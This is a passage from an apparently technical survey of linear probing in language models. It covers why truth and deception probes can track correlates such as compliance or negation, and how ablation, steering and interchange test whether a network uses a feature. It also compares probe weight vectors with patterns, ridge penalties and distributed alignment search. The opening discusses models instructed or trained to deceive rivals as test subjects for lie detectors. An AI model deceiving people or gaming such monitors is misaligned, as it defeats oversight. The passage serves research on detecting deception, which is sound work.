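The identification problem is even easier to see in Llama-3.1-8B, which Jayabahu instructed to deceive rivals, without any reward training. For one wording of the instruction, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on ally trials with that wording to one fitted on ally trials with a different wording. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so no test on allies could have predicted that their AUROCs on the same rival trials would be 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

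The jointly fitted probe may have done better simply because it had about twice as many training examples, including some labelled rival trials. The experiment shows that the bit was still linearly decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two concepts.

The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, the jointly fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 at a later layer, which is evidence that it read something the model had computed. But Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive only rivals in that version, so the most striking result was shown only for stated bits.

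Other studies have also found truth or deception probes scoring below chance, with AUROCs of about 0.37. Jayabahu doesn't show that aliasing caused those failures. The narrower conclusion is that a below-chance AUROC alone is not evidence that a model no longer represents the truth.

### Negated statements

Early truth probes failed in a similar way on a much simpler test. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small nonlinear classifiers on activations from 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, such as animals, companies and chemical elements. They tested each classifier on a topic left out of its training, so that it would have to rely on the model's belief rather than topic-specific patterns. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.

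Testing classifiers on a held-out topic can show whether they learned something specific to the training topics, but it can't distinguish truth from a property that accompanies truth in every topic. Nearly all the statements were affirmative, so the held-out topics gave little evidence of how the classifiers would handle negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifiers on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%. Across two topics and three layers, five of the six classifiers did worse than chance on negations.

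About half of the negated statements were true, so accuracy would have been about 50% if the word "not" had merely lowered every score. Accuracy of 37% means that the classifiers tended to score false negated statements above true ones, as they would if they were detecting whether the subject and the predicate belong together. A classifier that detected only this association, and detected it equally well with and without "not", would have had an accuracy of about 18%. The real classifiers probably detected a mixture of this association and something else, or detected the association less clearly in negated sentences.

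Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements from one topic to the training data and tested on negations from the other. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find truth without labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation confident probabilities that add up to 1. Probes for truth and for the word "not" both meet this requirement, so doing without labels didn't solve the identification problem. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and was right about truth 55% of the time.

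Marks and Tegmark responded by pairing the city statements with negated versions, and "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y". They also built a control set of nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a city statement's probability and its truth was 0.85. For the negated statements it was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in".

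The earlier arithmetic shows why pairing helps. Suppose truth moves activations by a along one axis, and close association moves them by b along a perpendicular axis. The mean difference between true and false statements is (a, b) for city statements and (a, −b) for negated ones, where association goes with falsehood. Pooling equal numbers of both cancels the association terms and leaves (a, 0).

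The cosine of the angle between the two mean differences is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). It is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when the two are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth dominates. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the two datasets separated in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and in aligned directions in later layers. The same affirmative training set can therefore produce an association probe at one layer and a truth probe at another.

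Training probes on statements and their opposites improved their accuracy on other datasets. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated, so probability alone can't explain the truth probes' success.

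These results are much better than Levinstein and Herrmann's, but the two studies used different statements, models, layers, token positions and kinds of probe. The improvement within Marks and Tegmark's experiments is therefore better evidence for pairing than the comparison between the studies.

### Crossed test sets

A crossed test set contains every combination of the target concept and a suspected correlate. With two yes/no concepts, it fills all four cells of the earlier table. If a probe ranks true answers above false ones both when the model follows its instruction and when it disobeys, the probe's scores can't depend on compliance alone.

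The researcher has to report results separately for each combination of truth and compliance. If the two agree on 90% of the test examples, a probe that detects only compliance will still predict truth with 90% accuracy overall. Computing AUROC within each setting also avoids a problem with thresholds. If negation lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking among negated statements doesn't change, but a threshold shared with statements that aren't negated may fail.

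Each cell also needs enough examples. Jayabahu calculates that a test requiring 25 examples on which the concepts disagree needs about 500 examples in total if the concepts agree 95% of the time, and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time.

Some cells are hard to fill correctly. For instance, separating lying from error requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that models trained to lie for such tests often don't meet this requirement, which makes earlier results from them hard to interpret.

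Even a perfect result rules out only the correlates that the test varied independently of the target. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have fit their original data as well as truth did, including "true and easy to verify online", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements. Testing every combination of truth and ten yes/no correlates would require 2,048 groups of statements, and "true unless P" would still fit every label for any property P that no test statement has.

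No labelled dataset can separate truth from what the labellers believe. The labels record their beliefs, so "the labellers believe this" fits every example, including any that they got wrong. Researchers can reduce the risk that a probe tracks those beliefs instead of truth by using only statements whose truth value is certain, but truth probes would be most useful for statements whose truth value nobody knows.

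Concepts that fit the same labels aren't all equally likely to be what a probe has found. It is useful for a network to represent how likely a text is or what an instruction asks for, but rarely useful to represent "true unless the statement mentions a lighthouse". The most important correlates to test are easy to compute, useful for predicting text and likely to change activations a lot. For lie detectors, these include compliance, the likelihood of the text and the persona the model has adopted. For probes of harmful intent, they include trigger words and phrasing.

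## What it means for a network to use a feature

A probe can detect exactly the concept its labels name without showing whether the network uses that concept. The fourth premise is that the network does use it, and testing this requires a definition of use that would allow an experiment to prove the premise false.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives the example of a language model choosing between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children … at us". The relevant feature is whether the subject is singular or plural. The network uses this feature if changing only its value inside the network would shift probability from "waves" to "wave".

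Let h be the activation at one place in the network (a layer and a token position), and let M(h) be the behaviour we measure when the later layers run from h. Let h[v] be the same activation with the feature set to v. The network uses the feature for that behaviour if, on the inputs under study, M(h[v]) changes as v varies over the values the feature naturally takes.

Whether a network uses a feature depends on the behaviour, the inputs and the place in the network. The subject's grammatical number matters for choosing between "wave" and "waves", but not between "waves" and "smiles". A test on past-tense sentences would find no dependence on number, because "waved" is both singular and plural. After the last attention step, information can't move between token positions, so an activation at "man" can no longer affect a verb predicted at a later position, even if a probe still reads the number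 from it perfectly.

### Four claims about a feature

Researchers often run four claims together:

1. The activations contain information about the feature.
2. A specified kind of probe can read the feature from them.
3. Later layers read the feature, so they compute something different when its value changes.
4. The measured behaviour depends on the feature's value.

A probe that succeeds on held-out examples establishes only the first two. If the behaviour depends on the feature at this place, later layers must read it. But they can also read a feature for something other than the measured behaviour, or read one that a linear probe can't, as the puzzle network did with "country".

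In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This was often because verbs such as "encodes" can describe either a correlation or a causal role. They attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable experiments.

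### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists also train linear classifiers on brain activity, often from fMRI scans, to predict what a person is seeing. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise an inference they call the "decoder's dictum", which treats a classifier's ability to decode information from a pattern of activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

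The brain has to decode its own signals, and a neuron that sums weighted inputs works much like a linear classifier. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) therefore takes linear decodability to show that a downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read the information.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any combination of inputs that separates the classes, whether or not the brain uses it. One study decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the primary visual cortex, but only 65% from V5/MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to motion. The classifiers seem to have relied on a response bias in V1 that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion.

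Showing that the decoded information predicts behaviour doesn't prove that the brain uses it either. A brain region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses but is in the wrong format for later regions to read. A classifier trained on activity from that region could still predict what the person will do.

Part of this criticism concerns the scanner, which measures thousands of neurons at once, whereas a probe on a language model has access to every number in the activation. But the point about greedy classifiers applies fully to language models. A later layer could in principle read any direction that a linear probe reads, but its trained weights respond only to certain directions, so a probe can decode information that the layer doesn't use.

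### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a test for each:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. A probe must predict it on held-out inputs.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task. Making the information less certain must degrade the output in an expected way.
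- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can get the property wrong. Correcting it must then improve the output in an expected way.

Researchers don't know in advance how later layers decode the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An edit counts as an ablation of the property only if it makes every plausible, successful probe for that property less certain and leaves probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. The first condition is there because later layers may use a version of the information that a particular probe misses. The second guards against damaging information about other properties.

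The output also has to change "in an expected way". Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating the subject's number makes the two equally likely, that is evidence that the model uses it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

No experiment can meet these conditions exactly, because nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore treats evidence for use as a matter of degree. The test also measures whether performance on a task gets worse, while the definition above requires only that behaviour changes. The difference matters when a network relies on a misleading cue, since removing the cue could improve its answers.

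Misrepresentation is the most disputed of the three criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for the paper's purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out and argues that a general account of representation should not depend on a chosen task.

A model's errors can help test whether it uses a feature. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Changing the feature from "verb" to "noun" should then make the model more likely to accept the sentence. If a network uses a feature, its output should reflect the feature's value even when that value differs from the true label.

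### Expressing a concept and relying on it

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between expression and reliance. Expression is how much of a concept is present in a model's activations or outputs. Reliance is whether the output would change if the concept changed. A model that screens résumés may express an applicant's gender in its activations without relying on it for the score. A model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm, although its answer expresses nothing harmful.

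A probe measures whether a feature is expressed in a network's activations, but the network uses the feature only if its output relies on it. Changing the gender on a résumé and rerunning the model can show whether the score depends on gender, but not which activations carry that dependence. To find out which ones do, researchers have to edit the activations themselves.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

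Let u be a vector of length 1 along the direction under test, so that u·h is the activation's component along it. The three standard edits are:

- **Ablation** removes the component: h − (u·h)u. A common variant replaces it with its average over a dataset, because zero may be an unusual value.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction: h + αu.
- **An interchange intervention** gives input B the component from input A: h_B + (u·h_A − u·h_B)u.

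For example, take u = (0.6, 0.8) and h_B = (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along u. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), and steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4). If h_A = (1, 8), which has a component of 7 along u, the interchange gives (5, 5). All three edits leave the part of h_B perpendicular to u unchanged.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether adding to the component is sufficient to produce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits both conclusions to the inputs and contexts tested, and warns that both edits can create activations that the network never produces by itself.

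An interchange tests whether behaviour depends on the feature's value in the right way. Swapping in the component from a sentence with a plural subject should change "waves" to "wave", while swapping it in from another sentence with a singular subject should leave "waves" unchanged. This test comes closest to the definition of use, because the new value is one the feature has for a real input.

The choice of inputs determines what information an interchange can locate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping activations between them can locate information about the landmark, but not about the language of the sentence, which is the same in both.

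A signal can also be necessary for a response without being sufficient. If a later component responds only when two signals are both present, removing either one stops the response, but restoring one while the other is missing does not bring it back.

### Four hard cases

The toy networks below show how much a null result can leave unresolved. Each activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂. The feature f is 0 or 1, and g is an unrelated feature. The researcher edits h₁ and measures the output y.

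| Situation | (h₁, h₂) | y | Set h₁ to 0 | Add 1 to h₁ | Swap in the other value of h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later layer reads h₁ | (f, g) | g | No change | No change | No change |
| h₁ and h₂ are redundant copies | (f, f) | 1 if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | No change | 0 becomes 1 | 0 becomes 1, but 1 stays 1 |
| h₁ affects only another output | (f, g) | g | No change | No change | No change |
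| h₁ merely varies with h₂ | (f, f) | h₂ | No change | No change | No change |

Ablation has no effect in any of the four networks, although three of them use f for something. Real experiments often produce similar null results. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found no clear effect of steering along a probe's direction in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, even though the probes were nearly perfect in all of them. Such a result doesn't show which of the four situations a network is in.

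Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction "causally disconnected" if changing an activation along it doesn't affect any later layer. For example, the hidden activation h of an MLP affects the rest of the network only through an output matrix W. If Wv = 0, then W(h + αv) = Wh for every α, so changing h along v has no effect on the rest of the network. If h has four times as many entries as the residual stream, such directions span at least three quarters of its dimensions.

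If later layers don't read a direction, a null result from editing along it is correct, but one null result isn't enough to show that the direction is unread. The researcher has to inspect the weights or show that edits along the direction leave all later computation unchanged. A positive result for an unread direction would mean that the edit had also changed something else. Normalisation can cause this in the residual stream. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so a large addition along an otherwise unread direction shrinks every other component.

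The network with two redundant copies of f uses f, since setting both entries to 0 changes y from 1 to 0. But if ablating one copy leaves y unchanged, that shows only that the behaviour doesn't need that copy while the other is intact. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that experiments removing one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. If ablating one copy did change y, that would mean the other couldn't fully replace it.

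Steering one copy of the feature can change the output even when ablating that copy doesn't, because the other copy doesn't cancel an added signal. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering for this reason. A positive steering result shows that later layers can respond to the steered copy, but not that they need it. Interchange results depend on the direction of the swap: putting a 1 into an input with f = 0 changes y, but putting a 0 into an input with f = 1 doesn't.

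*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) found that trained language models, too, encoded syntax redundantly. Its "dropout probes" are trained with random parts of the activation hidden, so they can't depend on a single copy of the syntactic information. Edits based on these probes showed that question-answering models used syntax, which edits based on standard probes had not shown.

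If a feature affects only a verb's tense and a researcher measures only the verb's number, the researcher will correctly find no effect on number, but this doesn't show that the feature is unused. Likewise, a positive result shows only that the network uses the feature for the output measured.

The unmeasured output may be an intermediate step. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a component can drive an intermediate feature without changing the final output.

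A previous analysis of how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists had found a feature that promotes the next item, but not what produced that feature. Mueller measured the feature's activation instead of the model's next-word prediction and found a chain of earlier features behind it, first for individual numbers, then for number sequences, then for increasing sequences.

A probe can find a direction that merely varies with the one the network uses. In the last toy network, h₁ always equals h₂, so a probe on h₁ predicts both the feature f and the output y perfectly. Ritchie and colleagues warn about this situation. A null result from editing h₁ correctly shows that y doesn't depend on h₁, but it doesn't show that the network ignores f.

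There is some evidence of this gap in language models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features that produce a probe's score mostly differ from those that drive the generated text. *Decodability is Not Causality* found a similar mismatch, with an overlap of only about 12%.

If ablating a direction changes the output, that direction overlaps with something the network reads, but it may not be the direction the network reads. For example, suppose the researcher tests u = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the unused entry and the used one. Ablating u turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and y falls from 1 to 0, even though the network reads only the used entry.

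An interchange can even make the output depend on f when it otherwise wouldn't. If the network's activation is instead (f, 0) and y is still h₂, the output is 0 on every natural input. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h₂ "dormant" because it could change the output but doesn't vary between the inputs. If the researcher swaps the component along u from an input with f = 1 into one with f = 0, the activation changes from (0, 0) to (½, ½), and y rises to ½. This happens because u combines h₂ with h₁, which varies with f but doesn't affect y.

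Swapping the whole activation instead gives (1, 0), and y stays at 0. An effect that appears only when the researcher swaps part of the activation is therefore a warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a swap along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations, so the size of the edit can't serve as a warning.

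## Why the probe's weight vector can miss the direction the network uses

Researchers fit a probe to activations and labels, without using any information about the later layers. Two networks that are identical up to layer 15 and different afterwards would therefore give the same probe at layer 15. The probe's weight vector w may still lie along the network's own direction for the concept, as the third premise says, but the fitting procedure only selects the combination of activation entries that best predicts the label.

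"The network's own direction" can mean either the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, which depends on the earlier layers, or the direction that later layers read. Even when these two are the same, the probe's weight vector w can be almost perpendicular to both.

### A perfect probe that points the wrong way

Suppose a concept z is either +1 or −1, and the activation has two entries:

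h₁ = z + d
h₂ = d/10

Here d is a distractor, a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 that varies independently of z. It could be random noise or another feature that the network represents, such as text length. The next layer uses only h₁.

If d is normally distributed, the sign of h₁ alone matches z only 84% of the time. But h₂ is d/10, so a probe can cancel the distractor by subtracting 10h₂: h₁ − 10h₂ = z + d − d = z. The weights (1, −10) recover z exactly, on the training data and on any new data.

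Yet h₂ doesn't depend on z. The average activation is (1, 0) when z = +1 and (−1, 0) when z = −1, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between (1, −10) and (1, 0) is 1/√101, or about 0.1, so the angle is about 84 degrees.

For an input with z = −1 and d = 0.5, edits along the two directions have these effects:

| Edit | h₁ (what the next layer reads) | h₂ | Probe's score |
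|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | 0.05 | −1 |
| Step of length 1 along w | −0.40 | −0.95 | 9.05 |
| Delete the component along w | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Step of length 1 along the mean difference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Delete the component along the mean difference | 0 | 0.05 | −0.5 |

The step along w raises the probe's score by about 10, five times the gap between the two classes, but moves h₁ by only 0.1. Deleting w sets the score to zero for every input but removes only z/101 from h₁, so the next layer still receives 0.99z + d. A researcher who checked this ablation with the probe would wrongly conclude that the concept was gone. An interchange along w that swaps in the component from an input with z = +1 raises h₁ by only 0.02, while a real change in z would raise it by 2.

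Suppose instead that the next layer also cancels the distractor, by reading h₁ − 10h₂. Then w matches the direction the layer reads, and steps along w have a large effect. But a step of length 1 changes h₂ by ten times its standard deviation, so the resulting activation is unlike any the network normally produces. By contrast, adding (2, 0) to an activation with z = −1 gives exactly the activation the network would have produced with z = +1 and the same d. Every later layer then responds as it would to a real change in z, whichever direction it reads.

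This argument for the mean difference assumes that z only adds a fixed vector to the activation and that nothing else in the data is correlated with z.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they often treated maps of a classifier's weights as maps of where the brain carries information. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give the example of a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut and might remove the wrong tissue, leaving behind what should have been removed. In the example above, (1, −10) is what they call the filter, which reads the concept out, and (1, 0) is the pattern, along which activations move.

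A filter's direction can depend more on the distractor than on the concept. To cancel a distractor completely, the filter must be perpendicular to the direction in which the distractor moves activations. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that when the distractor's direction rotates, the filter must rotate with it. If the concept's direction changes instead, changing the filter's length or sign is enough.

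In the two-entry example, d moves activations along (1, 0.1), which is perpendicular to (1, −10). If z affected h₂ instead, so that h₁ = d and h₂ = z + d/10, the perfect filter would be (−0.1, 1), which lies on the same line as (1, −10). So the line w lies on doesn't show which entry carries the concept.

The best filter has a simple general form. Let δ be the mean difference between the classes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages, which we assume is the same for both classes. Along a weight vector w, the class averages differ by w·δ, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. The best filter makes the first large relative to the second, so it maximises

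(w·δ)² / wᵀΣw

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

Σw = δ × (wᵀΣw)/(w·δ)

The fraction on the right is a single number, so Σw points along δ, and w points along Σ⁻¹δ. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, the same vector as Marks and Tegmark's corrected mean-difference probe. Haufe and colleagues give an example where the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the two channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 within each class and a covariance of −0.30. Σ⁻¹δ then points along (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first, although its average is the same in both classes. The score computed with these weights has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

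To get from a filter back to a pattern, we can ask how activations change on average as the score s = w·h rises. With activations centred on their mean, we look for a vector a such that

h = a × s + remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(h, s) = a × Var(s). Since s = w·h, the left side equals Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of all the activations, and so

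a = Cw / Var(s)

Haufe and colleagues prove that this is the only vector that works. In the two-entry example with equally common classes, C has 2 and 0.01 on its diagonal and 0.1 in both off-diagonal entries. Multiplying C by (1, −10) gives (2 − 1, 0.1 − 0.1) = (1, 0), which is the pattern.

Multiplying the best filter w by C always gives the direction of the mean difference δ. C is the within-class covariance Σ plus a multiple of δδᵀ, which comes from the gap between the classes. Σw points along δ, and so does δδᵀw, because it equals δ times the number δ·w. The result also holds exactly for any least-squares probe. Its weights are C⁻¹c, where c is the vector of covariances between the activations and the label. Multiplying by C gives c, which points along the mean difference when there are two classes. The pattern for such a probe therefore adds nothing the researcher couldn't have computed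 from the class averages.

Filter and pattern point the same way when δ lies along one of the principal axes of Σ. The simplest case is noise equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between directions. Kindermans and colleagues note that no choice of weights can cancel such noise, and that the shortest vector that recovers the concept then lies along the pattern. Networks usually represent many features at once, and we have no reason to expect those features to vary equally in all directions.

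A weight can also mislead by being too small. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two brain-scan measurements that carry the same signal. A penalty that favours sparse weights may keep one and give the other a weight of zero, although both are equally informative.

Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern will be poor if its filter extracts the signal poorly, because the noise left in the score shows up in the pattern. Neither a filter nor a pattern can separate a concept from its correlates in the data, but a filter, unlike a pattern, can also put large weights on entries that are statistically independent of the concept.

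### The gap in language models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measured this gap for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The probes predicted whether a patched-in activation would lead to the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weight vector and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 for both models.

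A cosine of 0.30 is still far from chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The weight vectors contain the pattern, but most of their length is in other directions. The probes were logistic, with a ridge penalty chosen in the usual way, for accuracy on held-out questions, and that penalty did not remove the mismatch.

The weight vectors were also less stable than the patterns and mean differences. The study fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Although any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, the median cosine between the weight vectors was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, or angles of about 34 degrees. The median was 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference. A researcher who treats w as the model's direction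 for a concept would therefore get a noticeably different direction from a slightly different set of questions.

These cosines show how far apart the vectors are, but not which of them later layers respond to. Steering experiments are needed to determine whether mean differences steer models better than weight vectors do.

### Why least squares inflates quiet directions

Cancelling a distractor is useful, and a probe with unlimited data would still do it. With limited data, a weight vector can also point the wrong way because of chance correlations. The formula for ridge weights in the first section shows how. Emneby and colleagues derive it along the principal axes of the data, where the squared error splits into a separate problem for each axis. If x_j is the coordinate of example j on one axis and f_j is its target value, both centred on zero, the weight w on that axis minimises

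Σ_j (w x_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ_j x_j² + λ) = Σ_j x_j f_j. Dividing by the number of examples n gives the formula in its earlier form:

w = covariance with the target / (variance along the axis + λ/n)

An axis with no real relation to the target will still have a small covariance with it in a sample of n examples. This covariance is typically about σ_x σ_f/√n, where σ_x is the standard deviation of activations along the axis and σ_f is that of the target. Least squares has λ = 0, so it divides the covariance by σ_x² and gives the axis a weight of about σ_f/(σ_x √n). The less activations vary along the axis, the larger this weight is.

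For example, suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. An unrelated axis with a standard deviation of 0.01 will get a weight of about 1.1 by chance, while an axis with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target will get a weight of 0.15. If these were the only two axes, w would point 82 degrees away from the correlated axis. But the unrelated axis would contribute only about 0.1% of the variance in the probe's score, so its effect on accuracy would be too small to notice. A ridge penalty of λ/n = 1.25 reduces the unrelated axis's weight to about 0.00009 and the correlated axis's weight to 0.11.

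The same formula explains the weights in the two-entry example, where nothing is due to chance. One of its principal axes is close to (−0.05, 1). Activations have a variance of only 0.005 along it and a covariance of −0.05 with z, so least squares gives it a weight of −10. A ridge penalty turns the probe towards the pattern, at a cost in accuracy:

| λ/n | Weight vector | Angle to the pattern | Accuracy |
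|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −10) | 84° | 100% |
| 0.01 | (1, −5) | 79° | 98% |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.91) | 42° | 86% |
| 1 | (1, −0.10) | 6° | 84% |

A researcher who chose λ for accuracy would choose zero and get the worst direction for editing. This helps explain why Haufe and colleagues say that regularisation doesn't make filters interpretable. In their simulation, a weak signal and a strong distractor overlapped across 64 channels. Unpenalised logistic weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44. A ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation raised this to 0.76, but the weights were still large in a region with no signal. Patterns computed from the same filters correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99.

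### Distributed alignment search

To find out whether a penalty turns w towards a direction the network uses, researchers need a reference direction that doesn't come from a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for one by intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to test whether a network implements a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables. The method has five steps:

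1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record both activations.
2. Rotate both activations, so that each new coordinate is a combination of the old entries.
3. Copy one or more of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
4. Rotate the result back and run the later layers on it.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output when the variable takes the source's value, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer.

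The network's weights stay fixed. When only one coordinate is swapped, the method amounts to learning the unit vector along which an interchange intervention works best. In the original method, researchers have to search manually for the number of coordinates to swap, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They found rotated coordinates for the two intermediate comparisons, and swapping those coordinates gave the predicted output every time. When they swapped groups of individual neurons instead, the best alignment from a systematic search gave the predicted output only 60% of the time.

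Because DAS searches for an effect, it can find one that reveals little about how the network normally works. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, where any success must come from exploiting random structure. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. DAS also has the naming problem from the second premise. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, it found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the subspace could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so it represented the two words rather than the relation between them.

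### Birth years and belief states

Emneby, Yocum and Allen compared least-squares probes, ridge probes and DAS directions in a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B. The toy model had learned to predict the symbol emitted at each step by a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor has to track a "belief state", the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The belief state and the correct prediction for any belief can be calculated exactly, so the researchers knew what output each intervention should produce.

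They probed the toy model for its belief state on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols. To test a probe, they added the smallest vector that would move the probe's reading from one belief to another, then compared the model's predictions with the correct ones for the new belief. The DAS reference here is a plane, since three probabilities that sum to one have only two degrees of freedom.

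Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, using layer 8 activations at the last token of each name. The prompt ended with "was born in 19", so the next token gave the decade. Ridge probes with different penalties gave a set of candidate directions. For each candidate, they replaced the component along it in one person's activation with the component from another's, and measured how close the expected decade came to the second person's. They selected the direction with the lowest intervention loss, the mean squared difference between the output and the correct output.

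| Model | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
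| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the least-squares probe predicted best but was nearly useless for intervening. Its loss in Llama-2-7B was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The selected ridge probe cut that loss roughly in half and did almost as well as DAS.

DAS trains on intervention loss, so it is unsurprising that it does well on it. The agreement between ridge and DAS is stronger evidence. Each ridge candidate was fit to predict birth years or beliefs, without any interventions. Interventions were used only to choose among about a dozen penalties. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector found this way is very unlikely to be within 26 degrees of the DAS direction by chance.

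Testing on held-out data revealed the least-squares probe's problem in Llama-2-7B but not in the toy model. In Llama-2-7B, its loss rose from 0.05 on the 80% of examples used for training to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy model, the least-squares probe's held-out loss was 0.00043, about a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, yet interventions along its directions had almost no effect. So a probe can generalise better than another and still give a worse direction.

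More data might well remove the warning in Llama-2-7B too. In standard theory, least squares with p weights and n examples has a training loss near σ²(1 − p/n) and a held-out loss near σ²/(1 − p/n), where σ² is the loss of the best linear predictor. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 training examples, the held-out loss should be 7.7 times the training loss, and the observed ratio is 7.6. The same formula gives a σ² of about 0.14, half the ridge probe's held-out loss, so with enough prompts least squares would have higher held-out accuracy than ridge. The extra data would shrink the weights due to chance but leave any weights that cancel distractors.

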